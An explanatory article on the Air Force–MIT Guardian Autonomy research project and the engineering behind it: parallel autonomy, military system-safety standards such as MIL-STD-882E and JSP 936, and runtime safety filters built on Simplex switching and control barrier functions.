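# Guardian Autonomy for Safe Decision Making in Military Autonomous Systems

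## What is Guardian Autonomy?

Guardian Autonomy for Safe Decision Making, also called Air Guardian, is a research project of the US Department of the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The project develops software that watches a pilot, either a person or another program, and helps or takes control when danger grows. It is part of the Department of the Air Force–MIT Artificial Intelligence Accelerator, a larger research programme on the MIT campus.

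The idea is older than the project. US fighters already carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and other military safeguards have much the same form. In what follows, a guardian is any system that watches a human or machine decision-maker and advises, corrects or overrides it to prevent harm. The word therefore covers the project's own systems and these older and parallel safeguards alike. (The US Space Force calls its members Guardians too, which explains some otherwise puzzling titles of Air Force documents.)

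### Advising, correcting and overriding

Automation carries out a fixed procedure under conditions that its designers foresaw, such as an autopilot holding 10,000 feet. Autonomy means that the machine chooses what to do from what it perceives, within a goal that people have set, as when a program finds its own way through an unmapped canyon. The boundary is not sharp, and a guardian may fall on either side. Auto GCAS acts without asking the pilot, but it is closer to automation because it responds to one kind of danger with one kind of manoeuvre. A neural network that has learned to fly from examples is closer to autonomy. A guardian can therefore be much simpler than the pilot or program it protects, and there is a case for keeping it simple, since engineers can check a simple system more thoroughly.

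The primary controller is the human or software whose commands the guardian checks. Suppose a pilot is flying low up a valley towards a ridge and looks down to read a display, holding the stick still. A guardian that only advises would sound a warning or draw a climbing path on the display, but the aircraft would keep following the stick. If the pilot looks up and starts a climbing left turn, but climbs too gently to clear the ridge, a guardian that corrects would keep the turn and add just enough climb. If the pilot never looks up, a guardian that overrides would ignore the stick, fly the climb itself and return control to the pilot once the aircraft is past the ridge.

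Advice, correction and override differ in how the command that reaches the aircraft, u, relates to the primary controller's command, u_p, and the guardian's command, u_g. Under advice, u = u_p. Under correction, u is as close to u_p as safety allows. Under an override, u = u_g regardless of u_p.

Advice takes no authority from the pilot, but it works only if the pilot notices it and has time to act. Correction requires a measure of what counts as a small change, and an override requires rules for when to start and stop. Mistakes also do more harm at higher levels of intervention. A nuisance activation, in which the guardian intervenes without any real danger, is an irritation if it produces a warning but could be a hazard if it produces a pull-up. Software acting as the primary controller can use advice only if its designers gave it a way to receive it, so a guardian over an AI pilot would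 normally correct or override.

### Parallel autonomy in cars

The project grew directly out of work on cars at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), whose director, the roboticist Daniela Rus, leads the Guardian team. *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus, 2018) describes three ways for a person and a machine to share control of a vehicle. In series autonomy, the person orders a function and the vehicle carries it out, as in most self-driving cars. In interleaved autonomy, the two take turns driving. In parallel autonomy, the person drives the whole time while the machine runs in the background as a "guardian angel".

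Naser, Dorhout and colleagues argue for parallel autonomy in *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform* on the grounds that humans are good at active control and poor at monitoring. Once a self-driving system works fairly reliably, the person meant to supervise it starts to trust that it always will. Parallel autonomy swaps these jobs, so the human drives and the machine monitors.

In 2017 Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Ten times a second, their planner looks up to nine seconds ahead and searches for the steering and acceleration that minimise, summed over the steps of the plan, the cost

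J = β·w(t)·J_h + (1 − w(t))·J_t

J_h measures how far the plan departs from the steering angle and acceleration the driver is currently commanding. J_t measures the quality of the path by how close it runs to the middle of the lane, how much progress it makes and how smooth it is. The weight w(t) = exp(−αt) falls from 1 to 0.1 in half a second, so the driver's current command dominates the immediate future and has very little effect after that. The weight falls quickly because the planner has no forecast of what the driver will do next. The constant β sets how strongly the car follows the driver.

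The plan must also satisfy a separate set of safety constraints, even when breaking them would improve it by other measures. The car must stay within the edges of the road, keep its rate of turn below a limit, and stay outside an ellipse around every other vehicle. Each ellipse grows as that vehicle's future position becomes less certain. The car then executes the first step of the plan, and the planner starts again.

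Schwarting and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with a person using a physical steering wheel and pedals. They generated 50 random left turns across traffic and deliberately entered unsafe commands that would have caused crashes without the system. No collisions occurred. When the driver was calm, the system's output barely differed from the driver's, and when that driver waited at the junction longer than safety required, the car also waited.

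This is decent evidence that the planner intervenes as little as its designers intended, but weaker evidence about safety on a road. Even with no collisions in fifty runs, the true collision rate could be nearly 6%, by the usual 95% bound. Schwarting and colleagues also assumed that the car knows where every other vehicle is and receives a forecast, with uncertainty, of where each one will go. This information is among the hardest for a real car to obtain.

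Naser and colleagues put a cruder version on a real car, a 2015 Toyota Prius V, by splicing into the cables between the driver's controls and the car's computers. Their software compares the driver's speed and steering angle with its own recommendations. When either goes past a limit, the software takes over until the car is back within it, then returns control. In the terms used above, the Prius system overrides the driver, whereas the 2017 planner corrects. The switching worked on closed tracks, though the car took about half a second to slow to the safe speed after the software applied the brakes. Control also passed back and forth often enough that the team planned a filter to reduce takeovers.

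The Prius team also argue that guardian software should be no worse than the driver alone, because it can always do nothing when it is uncertain of the right action. This reasoning would apply to any guardian, but it holds only if the software can detect its uncertainty. A guardian that mistakes a shadow for a wall and brakes hard makes the situation worse.

Toyota's research arm helped pay for both pieces of work and was developing its own system, Toyota Guardian, which alerts the driver and nudges the car back when it nears the edge of a safe region. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), chief executive Gill Pratt says modern fighter jets inspired the system. The pilot of such a jet moves the stick, and a flight control system translates the pilot's intent into movements that keep the aircraft within a safety envelope.

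Toyota says this kind of blended control is much more difficult in a car, because the envelope depends on how the vehicle perceives and predicts everything around it as well as on its own dynamics. An aircraft flying low through a canyon has some of the same difficulty. Toyota also meant its Guardian to check self-driving systems from any maker, in which case the primary controller is a machine.

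### The AI Accelerator

The AI Accelerator, which took the idea to military aircraft, began in 2019, when the Department of the Air Force signed a cooperative agreement with MIT. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT and U.S. Air Force sign agreement to launch AI Accelerator*, the Air Force planned to invest about $15 million a year in the whole Accelerator, of which Guardian Autonomy is one part, and the two sides expected to support at least ten projects. The first call for proposals went out in 2019, and work on the projects started in January 2020.

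The department usually advertises the topics it wants to fund and waits for applicants. For the Accelerator, it chose the first ten projects jointly with MIT, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT*. Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the Accelerator's Air Force director, told the magazine that every project had to be useful to society as well as to the military. Autonomy for safe decision-making was one of the subjects being researched at the time. The first projects ran for three years and included 15 lines of research, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's account of its history, and the number of projects has since passed 20.

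On May 7, 2024, Rus and the Air Force's chief of staff, Gen. David Allvin, held a ceremony at MIT to mark the renewal of the agreement for another five years. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's announcement, *Accelerating Into the Future* (2024), credits the whole programme with nearly 500 papers and gives examples of research that had helped the Air Force, including a scheduling assistant at four flying squadrons and a demonstration that an aircraft can navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. The example closest to a guardian is a successful test of autonomous flight with a "liquid" neural network, which is closely related to the kind that the project's researchers use. The announcement doesn't mention a system that takes over from a pilot. This is only weak evidence because the list is a selection, but it is consistent with a project that was still at the research stage.

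Rus leads the Guardian team for MIT. According to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's home page, she is also the MIT director of the whole Accelerator, alongside a director from the Air Force. Bryan Reid leads the work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded centre for national security research. Maj. Daniel Durbin is the liaison with the Air Force.

Each of the Accelerator's projects has such military staff working inside the research team. According to Hamilton, they write some of the code and tell the researchers how a pilot would use a given tool, or what a pilot would be thinking at that moment. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts their number at more than ten across all projects. The Accelerator continues to bring in service members, and in February 2026 it reported that an airman of the Massachusetts National Guard had completed a five-month fellowship at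 MIT.

### Aims and published results

According to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's project page, a guardian should use past data to suggest actions to a human, combine inputs from sensors and other sources, and identify short-term risks. It should also reason about the "intentions and behaviors" of its operator and of other agents, both cooperative and adversarial, to find the best course of action. The team wants its algorithms to learn from experts how to respond to surprises and, in the longer run, to anticipate hazards.

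*AirGuardian* (Knapp, 2020), a master's thesis supervised by Rus, extends parallel autonomy from cars to fixed-wing aircraft. The eventual goal was a plane that pilot and software fly jointly, but the thesis develops only the software's half and tests it on flight through canyons. Knapp experimented with imitation learning, in which a program copies examples of good behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Using camera images and depth maps, the program flew stably through canyons it had not met before, with gusts of wind and changes of terrain. This was a sensible place to start, because a guardian has to be able to fly before it can take over from a pilot, but the thesis leaves open when the software should step in.

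Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022) addressed that question in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, which was partly funded by the Accelerator. They trained a neural network on two hours of expert flying and compared the parts of the scene it relied on with where a pilot was looking. The guardian took control when the mismatch was large. When six people flew in a simulator, the guardian's help reduced their collision rate from 46% to 23%.

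A published result therefore supports learning from experts and, indirectly, detecting short-term risk. The support for detecting risk is indirect because a mismatch of attention is a symptom of danger and does not measure how near the aircraft is to a crash. Gaze is evidence of a pilot's attention but does not establish the pilot's intentions, since a pilot can stare at a ridge while meaning to skim it. Research on cars has come closer to reasoning about the operator's intentions. *CARPAL* (2020) predicts the paths a driver may be about to take, estimates how far to trust those predictions, and uses both to decide whether to intervene.

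The two flight studies offer less on the remaining aims. Knapp's use of depth maps alongside camera images is a small step towards fusing sensors. Yin and colleagues' guardian takes control of the aircraft, so their trials do not show whether a pilot would follow its suggestions. Their simulated canyon contained waypoints and obstacles but no adversary trying to bring the aircraft down.

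## What counts as a safe decision in a military system?

Before engineers can build a guardian, someone has to specify what it should prevent. In a military system, a "safe" decision can mean that the vehicle does not crash, that nobody on the friendly side gets hurt, that the mission does not fail, or that civilians suffer no unlawful harm. These definitions usually agree in peacetime training but can conflict under threat. A safety filter's mathematical definition of safety does not determine which of them to use, because it starts from rules that people have already written.

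### One flight and four kinds of safety

Suppose an uncrewed jet is sent up a valley at 200 feet, hidden from an enemy radar, to destroy a missile launcher whose position a commander has approved as a target. Two helicopters full of troops will cross the same valley twenty minutes later. Halfway up, dust blocks the jet's terrain sensor, and its guardian can no longer determine whether the jet will clear the next ridge.

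A guardian that exists only to prevent crashes would climb. The jet would then clear the ridge but come into view of the radar, and the launcher might shoot it down. Turning back keeps the jet away from both, but leaves the launcher working when the helicopters arrive. Carrying on at 200 feet gives the helicopters their best chance and puts the jet at the most risk of hitting the ground. Now suppose the launcher has also moved next to an occupied block of flats. Destroying it would still protect the troops and complete the mission, but it might kill so many civilians that the law of war forbids the attack. (That law tolerates some civilian harm, so a lawful attack is not necessarily a harmless one.)

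The jet can't slow down and stop, as a car that loses its sensors often can, and if it turns back, the helicopter crews are left in danger. There is also no time to ask anyone, because at 450 knots the jet covers two kilometres in under nine seconds. The commander has to decide before take-off which kind of safety comes first.

*Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the unintended harm a defence system causes from the harm it is meant to cause and the harm an outside threat causes. For example, firing a ground-based air defence battery drops debris on buildings, but not deploying the battery lets the attack through. Braun and colleagues therefore want designers to compare deploying a system with not deploying it. For the jet, turning back is a smaller-scale version of not deploying.

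This comparison is difficult because engineers can test how often a jet hits ridges, but the harm from an outside threat depends on what an enemy will do, which Braun and colleagues concede is extremely hard to calculate. If designers count only what they can measure, the guardian will turn back too often.

### How the US standard rates a hazard

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is the standard method American programmes use to find and manage such dangers. It defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. No armed jet could meet that definition, so the working goal, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out, is acceptable risk, meaning risk that the responsible authority will accept without further mitigation.

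The standard covers mishaps, which are events that cause unintentional harm. The jet hitting a ridge or falling on a village is a mishap, but the destruction of the launcher is not. Read strictly, the definition also excludes the loss of a helicopter to enemy fire after the jet has turned back. The standard treats mission success separately, as a limit on the whole effort, with programmes pursuing acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost".

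The process has eight elements. The programme manager and contractor document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, list possible mitigations, choose and apply some of them, verify that they work, obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and monitor the risks for the rest of the system's life. To find hazards, they study the hardware, software, human interfaces, intended use and records of past mishaps. They record each hazard in a tracking system. For the jet, one entry might read "AI pilot commands a path that meets the ground", with loss of the aircraft as the mishap.

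They then rate the severity of the mishap. Any one of the results in a row is enough to put it in that category.

| Severity | People | Financial loss | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Irreversible significant impact |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Reversible significant impact |
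| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Reversible moderate impact |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness costing no working day | Under $100,000 | Minimal impact |

If the jet costs $20 million, its loss is Catastrophic even when it crashes in an empty desert, while the same loss of a $500,000 drone would be Marginal. The scale puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same category, so it merges two of the four meanings of safety. A guardian tuned to it would have no reason to protect a soldier over an expensive aircraft. Programmes can get approval for a different scale.

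Severity and probability together give the risk level. The standard defines each probability level in words, and an optional appendix adds example numbers.

| Probability over the life of one item | Example number | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | 1% to under 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
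| Occasional (C): likely to occur sometime | 0.1% to under 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): unlikely but possible | One in a million to under 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): may never occur | Under one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F): cannot occur | Zero | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Suppose the unguarded jet hits the ground once in every 100,000 hours of low flying. Measured per flight hour, that probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. But the appendix also lets a programme measure probability over the life of one aircraft. Over 4,000 hours the chance is about 4%, which is Probable under the example numbers, and the matrix then rates the risk High. The verbal definitions suggest a lower category, since "will occur several times" hardly describes a 4% chance. The standard requires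 each programme to record the numerical definitions it uses, so a reviewer can at least see which choice produced the rating.

The preferred mitigation is a design that removes the hazard, followed in order by a design change that reduces it, engineered features or devices, warnings, and lastly signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A ban on low flying would remove most of this hazard, but it would also prevent the mission. A guardian that takes control is an engineered feature, while one that only alerts a remote operator is a warning, which ranks one step lower. If tests show that the guardian prevents 99 of every 100 ground impacts, the risk falls to Medium per flight hour and to Serious over the aircraft's life. In this matrix, the risk from a Catastrophic hazard cannot fall to Low unless the hazard is eliminated.

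The guardian can also create hazards. For example, a nuisance activation could pull the jet up into another aircraft, which would be a mishap. A pull-up that exposes the jet to a missile is harder to classify, because the enemy intends the damage. A programme that followed only the matrix could credit the guardian with every crash it prevents but ignore its part in a shoot-down.

Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. Separate acquisition rules determine who has that authority, but the standard requires a user representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. If mishap reports later show that the risk is higher than it seemed, the authority has to decide again. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that an urgent need in combat may justify accepting unmitigated risk. Braun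 and colleagues observe that the people who accept a risk are not always the ones who bear it. Villagers under the jet's route, for example, have no representative in this procedure.

### How freely the software acts

The matrix works less well for software. According to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data", and engineers can't estimate software reliability as they do for hardware. The standard therefore replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has. The table below combines the five control categories with severity to give a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

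| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, and nothing else can reliably detect an error and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: issues commands that another controller must complete, with several independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
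| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. It concerns whether anything can catch the software's mistakes, however simple the software is.

The index sets the "level of rigour", the standard's term for the safety analysis and testing required. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of this work.

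The jet's AI pilot, flying alone, is in category 1 and has an index of 1. Adding an independent guardian that can react in time moves the pilot to category 2, but for a Catastrophic hazard the index is still 1. The guardian makes the jet safer, but its developers must do as much analysis as before. To reach index 2, they would need several independent safeguards against ground impact and another controller that completes each of the pilot's commands. A safety filter that every command must pass through, together with a second monitor that uses a different sensor, might qualify.

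The guardian also needs a rating. If it can take control of the jet and cause a crash that nothing else can prevent, it is category 1 software with an index of 1. This strengthens the case for a simple guardian, because index 1 requires code analysis, and a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which comes from millions of learned numbers.

A programme that skips the work required at index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager can then either pay for the work or ask the authority to accept the risk. An AI pilot that nobody can fully analyse may therefore still fly if a sufficiently senior authority accepts the risk.

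Another optional appendix suggests that, once the work is complete, any defect be rated by how many independent safeguards could still prevent disaster. A defect that could lose the jet is High risk if no safeguard remains, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. A potentially catastrophic fault can therefore rate Low, which the main matrix never permits. Safeguards count separately only if they are truly independent, so a guardian and a backup monitor that use the same faulty terrain map count as one.

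### Official guidance on machine learning

The department's September 2023 revision of the standard, known as Change 1, concerned civilians. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, it defined civilian harm from military operations and added civilian harm requirements to the examples of requirements that a programme should identify at the start. The plan behind the revision called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. The standard already counted accidental injury to the public as a mishap, and Change 1 brought it closer to the civilian meaning of safety. None of the changes Hales lists deals with machine learning.

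Officials knew of that omission. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the cover letter of a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, which the Air Force wrote in January 2021. The letter calls the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" and explains that software safety analysis had always assumed deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input. The draft was to include a separate criticality index for AI, which was unfinished. Green also describes fourteen tasks that Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, devised for checking AI functions from requirements through testing.

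DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and the new version still needed approval. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version.

Test guidance has changed faster. A guidebook on autonomous systems from the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that the performance of black-box AI is unknown in untested scenarios. It adds that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. That shift is somewhat at odds with a procedure that requires the users' representative to agree to the risk. A companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems (US Department of Defense, 2025) says that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any particular test.

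### Can anyone estimate the risk of learned software?

Critics doubt that the standard's approach can work for machine learning. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that safety certification assumes deterministic software and does not accommodate the way AI components fail, and that adversaries weaken any argument based on testing alone. A programme would also need about three million flight hours without a crash into the ground to show with 95% confidence that a jet has less than one such crash per million hours. Retraining the network could make much of that evidence obsolete.

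One reply is that the standard doesn't require a probability of software failure and relies on rigour instead. This is true but only partly helps, because the prescribed analysis suits written code better than learned behaviour. It also doesn't address an older complaint. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) says that the standard confuses two technical meanings of risk, one about accidents and one about development. For example, "High" risk can mean that jets are likely to crash or that the code hasn't been fully checked.

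Other researchers think estimation is possible. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) examines whether engineers can adapt probabilistic safety assessment to learned components, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes a way to do it. Engineers start with a tolerable rate for a system-level accident, break it down into the component failures that could cause it, and use a reliability model to estimate whether the learned component stays within its share of that rate. This seems reasonable for modest claims. For example, three hundred crash-free runs are enough to show a crash rate below about 1% under the test conditions. But that estimate may not hold under other conditions, which an enemy has every reason to seek out.

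*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) starts from the hazards. It traces how a wrong output from the learned component could lead to each hazard, then derives safety requirements with explicit criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria may come from the performance of an existing system. For the jet, that could be the record of human pilots in the same kind of valley, if such a record exists.

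A more radical approach starts from possible losses instead of probability. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how an Army aviation safety office fits system-theoretic process analysis into the standard's eight elements. Analysts ask what each stakeholder could lose, map who or what controls the system, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in a given context. An action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, takes it when it shouldn't, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late.

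For the jet's climb, this means failing to climb before a ridge, climbing into radar view, climbing too late, and levelling off too soon. The analysis can therefore include the shoot-down that the matrix leaves out. It can also cover all four meanings of safety, because the losses are based on what stakeholders value and Mutuel counts commanders and noncombatants as stakeholders. It does not estimate how likely these losses are, so an authority would still be accepting a risk of unknown size. Mutuel calls such methods an avenue but not a complete solution.

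The critics are right about very small probabilities, and no reply to them provides a trustworthy one-in-a-million figure for a machine-learned pilot facing an enemy. Designers can depend less on such a figure by limiting what the learned software can do and making sure their strongest evidence shows that those limits hold.

### The UK's JSP 936

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, covers AI throughout the ministry, from personnel software to weapons. It requires measures that "constrain or bound the system's behaviours", partly because the bounds make the risk easier to quantify. These measures may restrict where the system operates, when it operates, or what it can do. The jet's guardian could enforce all three kinds of restriction, for instance by keeping the jet inside a corridor, returning it to base at a set time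 and preventing it from releasing a weapon outside the target area.

The directive supplements existing British safety standards with an ethical risk rating for each use of AI, based on impact and likelihood. The part of the ministry that owns the project handles Moderate and Minor risks, and a defence-wide body handles Major ones. Severe and Critical risks need approval from the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, from ministers. An armed jet would get special attention because it uses AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force.

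Who approves depends on the residual risk, which is rated as if all controls are in place and working as intended. If the guardian is one of those controls and the evidence that it works is weak, the risk could be rated too low and the decision could go to someone too junior.

The ministry also addresses the problem of learned software more openly than the US standard does. It acknowledges that developers of machine learning often can't trace high-level requirements down to the details of the software, and it forbids AI where the resulting uncertainty is too great. Elsewhere it allows some wrong outputs if the system as a whole still behaves acceptably, which describes an erratic AI pilot supervised by a reliable guardian. It also allows developers to argue that the AI poses no more risk than the person or technology it replaces.

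Developers must show that the AI behaves safely in conditions its designers didn't plan for, and consider whether it should "fail safe" or "fail operational" in such conditions. In the valley, failing safe might mean turning back, and failing operational would mean continuing with whatever sensors still work. JSP 936 doesn't specify which to use. It allows that ethical risks may require trade-offs with military effectiveness, and makes a designated senior officer in each major branch of the ministry responsible for identifying and managing those risks.

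The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. The ethical risk assessment toolkit is in a second part, which is unavailable to the general public according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI project teams. Outsiders therefore can't check what would make the jet's risk Severe rather than Major. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including what counts as adequate evidence.

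## How does a safety filter keep a controller within bounds?

A safety filter sits between the primary controller and the vehicle, passing safe commands and changing unsafe ones. Engineers also call this run time assurance, because the check happens while the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial led by Kerianne Hobbs, then at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes the main designs and the mathematics behind them.

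The filter works from the vehicle's current state and the requested command. It doesn't depend on how the primary controller chose that command, so developers can replace or retrain the controller without reanalyzing the filter. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders program its robots remotely, relies on this. Verifying the outsiders' code would take the staff far too long, so a filter prevents collisions by changing the robots' commands only as much as necessary. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

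### Why obeying the rules now is not enough

Suppose a vehicle is 400 m from a wall and heading straight for it at 60 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The only safety rule is that it must not hit the wall.

The constraint set contains all states that currently break no safety rule. Here, a state is the vehicle's distance d from the wall and its speed v, and the set includes every state in which the vehicle is short of the wall. It even includes the state one metre from the wall at 60 m/s, where the vehicle is a sixtieth of a second from crashing and no brake could prevent it.

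The safe set is smaller. It contains the states from which the vehicle can still obey every rule for all future time. At 60 m/s the vehicle needs v²/(2×5) = 360 m to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2×5) = 400 − 360 = 40 m

While moving towards the wall, the vehicle is in the safe set when h is zero or more. At 400 m, the highest safe speed is therefore about 63 m/s.

A filter has to achieve forward invariance, which means that a state that starts in the safe set S stays in it: if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every later time t. Forward invariance depends on both the vehicle and its controller. The set is forward invariant under full braking, because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall and h stays at 40 m, but it is not forward invariant under a controller that holds the speed at 60 m/s.

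Designers can easily write down a constraint set, but finding a safe set inside it is much harder. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) distinguish the two in *Braking within Barriers* because limited brakes or control surfaces may be unable to keep a vehicle inside the constraint set.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex design has a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. If the monitor finds that the requested command keeps the vehicle in the safe set, the switch passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over completely.

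Suppose the primary controller requests zero acceleration. The margin then shrinks by 60 m every second, so Simplex lets the request through for 40/60 ≈ 0.67 s. It then brakes fully with 360 m left, and the vehicle stops at the wall twelve seconds later.

A computer does this in steps. In the tutorial's algorithm, the filter calculates where the requested command would put the vehicle one step later, and accepts the command only if that next state is safe. At ten checks a second, the margin is 4 m after 0.6 s and one more step at 60 m/s would make it −2 m, so braking starts at 0.6 s. Designers usually add a buffer and switch when h falls below some small positive number. (The tutorial prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would apply the backup everywhere except near the edge.)

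The filter also needs a rule for handing control back. An unlatched filter does so as soon as the request becomes acceptable again. In the example, once braking has brought the speed down to 40 m/s, a single step at constant speed would use up exactly the remaining 4 m. The filter would therefore release the brakes for a tenth of a second, then brake hard again. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and jolt passengers. A latched filter avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

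Simplex is crude but comparatively easy to verify. The standards body ASTM used it as the basis for the first standard on run time assurance for uncrewed aircraft, and a second edition allowed for other kinds of filter.

The main drawback is that the primary controller can use only states from which the backup is certain to recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, ease this restriction by giving the filter several backup controllers and working out the safe region for current conditions as the robot moves. Their design kept a path-following robot safe when they injected faults and when the primary controller was a network trained to copy examples. They tested it in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot.

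### Making the smallest sufficient change

An optimising filter, which the tutorial calls an active set invariance filter, corrects the controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. The filter needs a test for whether a command is acceptable.

The obvious test is that h must not be falling when it reaches zero. This is correct but not very practical, because it has no effect until the vehicle is exactly on the edge. A control barrier function extends the test to the whole safe set. It is a function h, positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, for which some available command always satisfies

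dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt). The condition ensures that the product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). If h starts positive it can therefore never reach zero in finite time.

For the vehicle, let u be the commanded acceleration, with braking negative. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so

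dh/dt = −v − (2v/10)u = −v(1 + u/5)

With v = 60 m/s, h = 40 m and α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes −60(1 + u/5) ≥ −20, which simplifies to u ≤ −3.33 m/s². The filter then solves an optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_p)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and u ≥ −5

Here u_p is the primary controller's request. If the request is zero, the nearest permitted command is braking at about 3.3 m/s². A request to brake at 4 m/s² would pass unchanged. The braking increases as the margin shrinks, reaching about 4.3 m/s² after two seconds and 4.7 m/s² after four. On a real vehicle, u is a list of commands, but the condition is still linear in u for most vehicle models. The problem is then a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

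A solution always exists in this example because full braking makes dh/dt zero, which is never less than −αh. This depends on the choice of h. With h = d, dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't contain u, so the filter would have no command to adjust. The stopping-distance term makes dh/dt depend on braking. Where such a term is hard to find, designers can use higher-order barrier functions, which also constrain how fast the rate of change itself can vary.

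The value of α determines how early the filter acts. In the table, the vehicle approaches at a steady 60 m/s. The last column gives the braking if the filter stays off until 400 m.

| α (per second) | Distance at which braking starts | Initial braking if switched on at 400 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 960 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 480 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1 | 420 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 2 | 390 m | None yet |

With α = 0.5, a filter that had been running all along would have started braking 80 m earlier. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same trade-off for filters that work in steps. At one extreme, the filter only checks that the next state is safe, much as Simplex does, and at the other it allows hardly any loss of margin and intervenes early. A small α gives a gentler ride, but a pilot may well find the filter a nuisance because it brakes long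 before it needs to.

### Computing the safe set beforehand or simulating the backup

Either kind of filter has to know whether a state is safe, and there are two ways to find out. An explicit monitor uses a safe set that engineers computed beforehand, like the formula for h. Checking a state against this set in flight takes almost no time. But according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), barrier functions such as h are generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems and usually cover only part of the true safe set. A filter that uses one will therefore refuse some safe commands.

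An implicit monitor instead simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state many times a second. For the vehicle, it would simulate full braking, calculate that the vehicle stops after 12 s and 360 m, and classify the state as safe. The simulated path must obey every rule throughout and end in a backup set, a small set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. The backup set can be a standstill for cars, a circling path for fixed-wing aircraft or a safe orbit for spacecraft.

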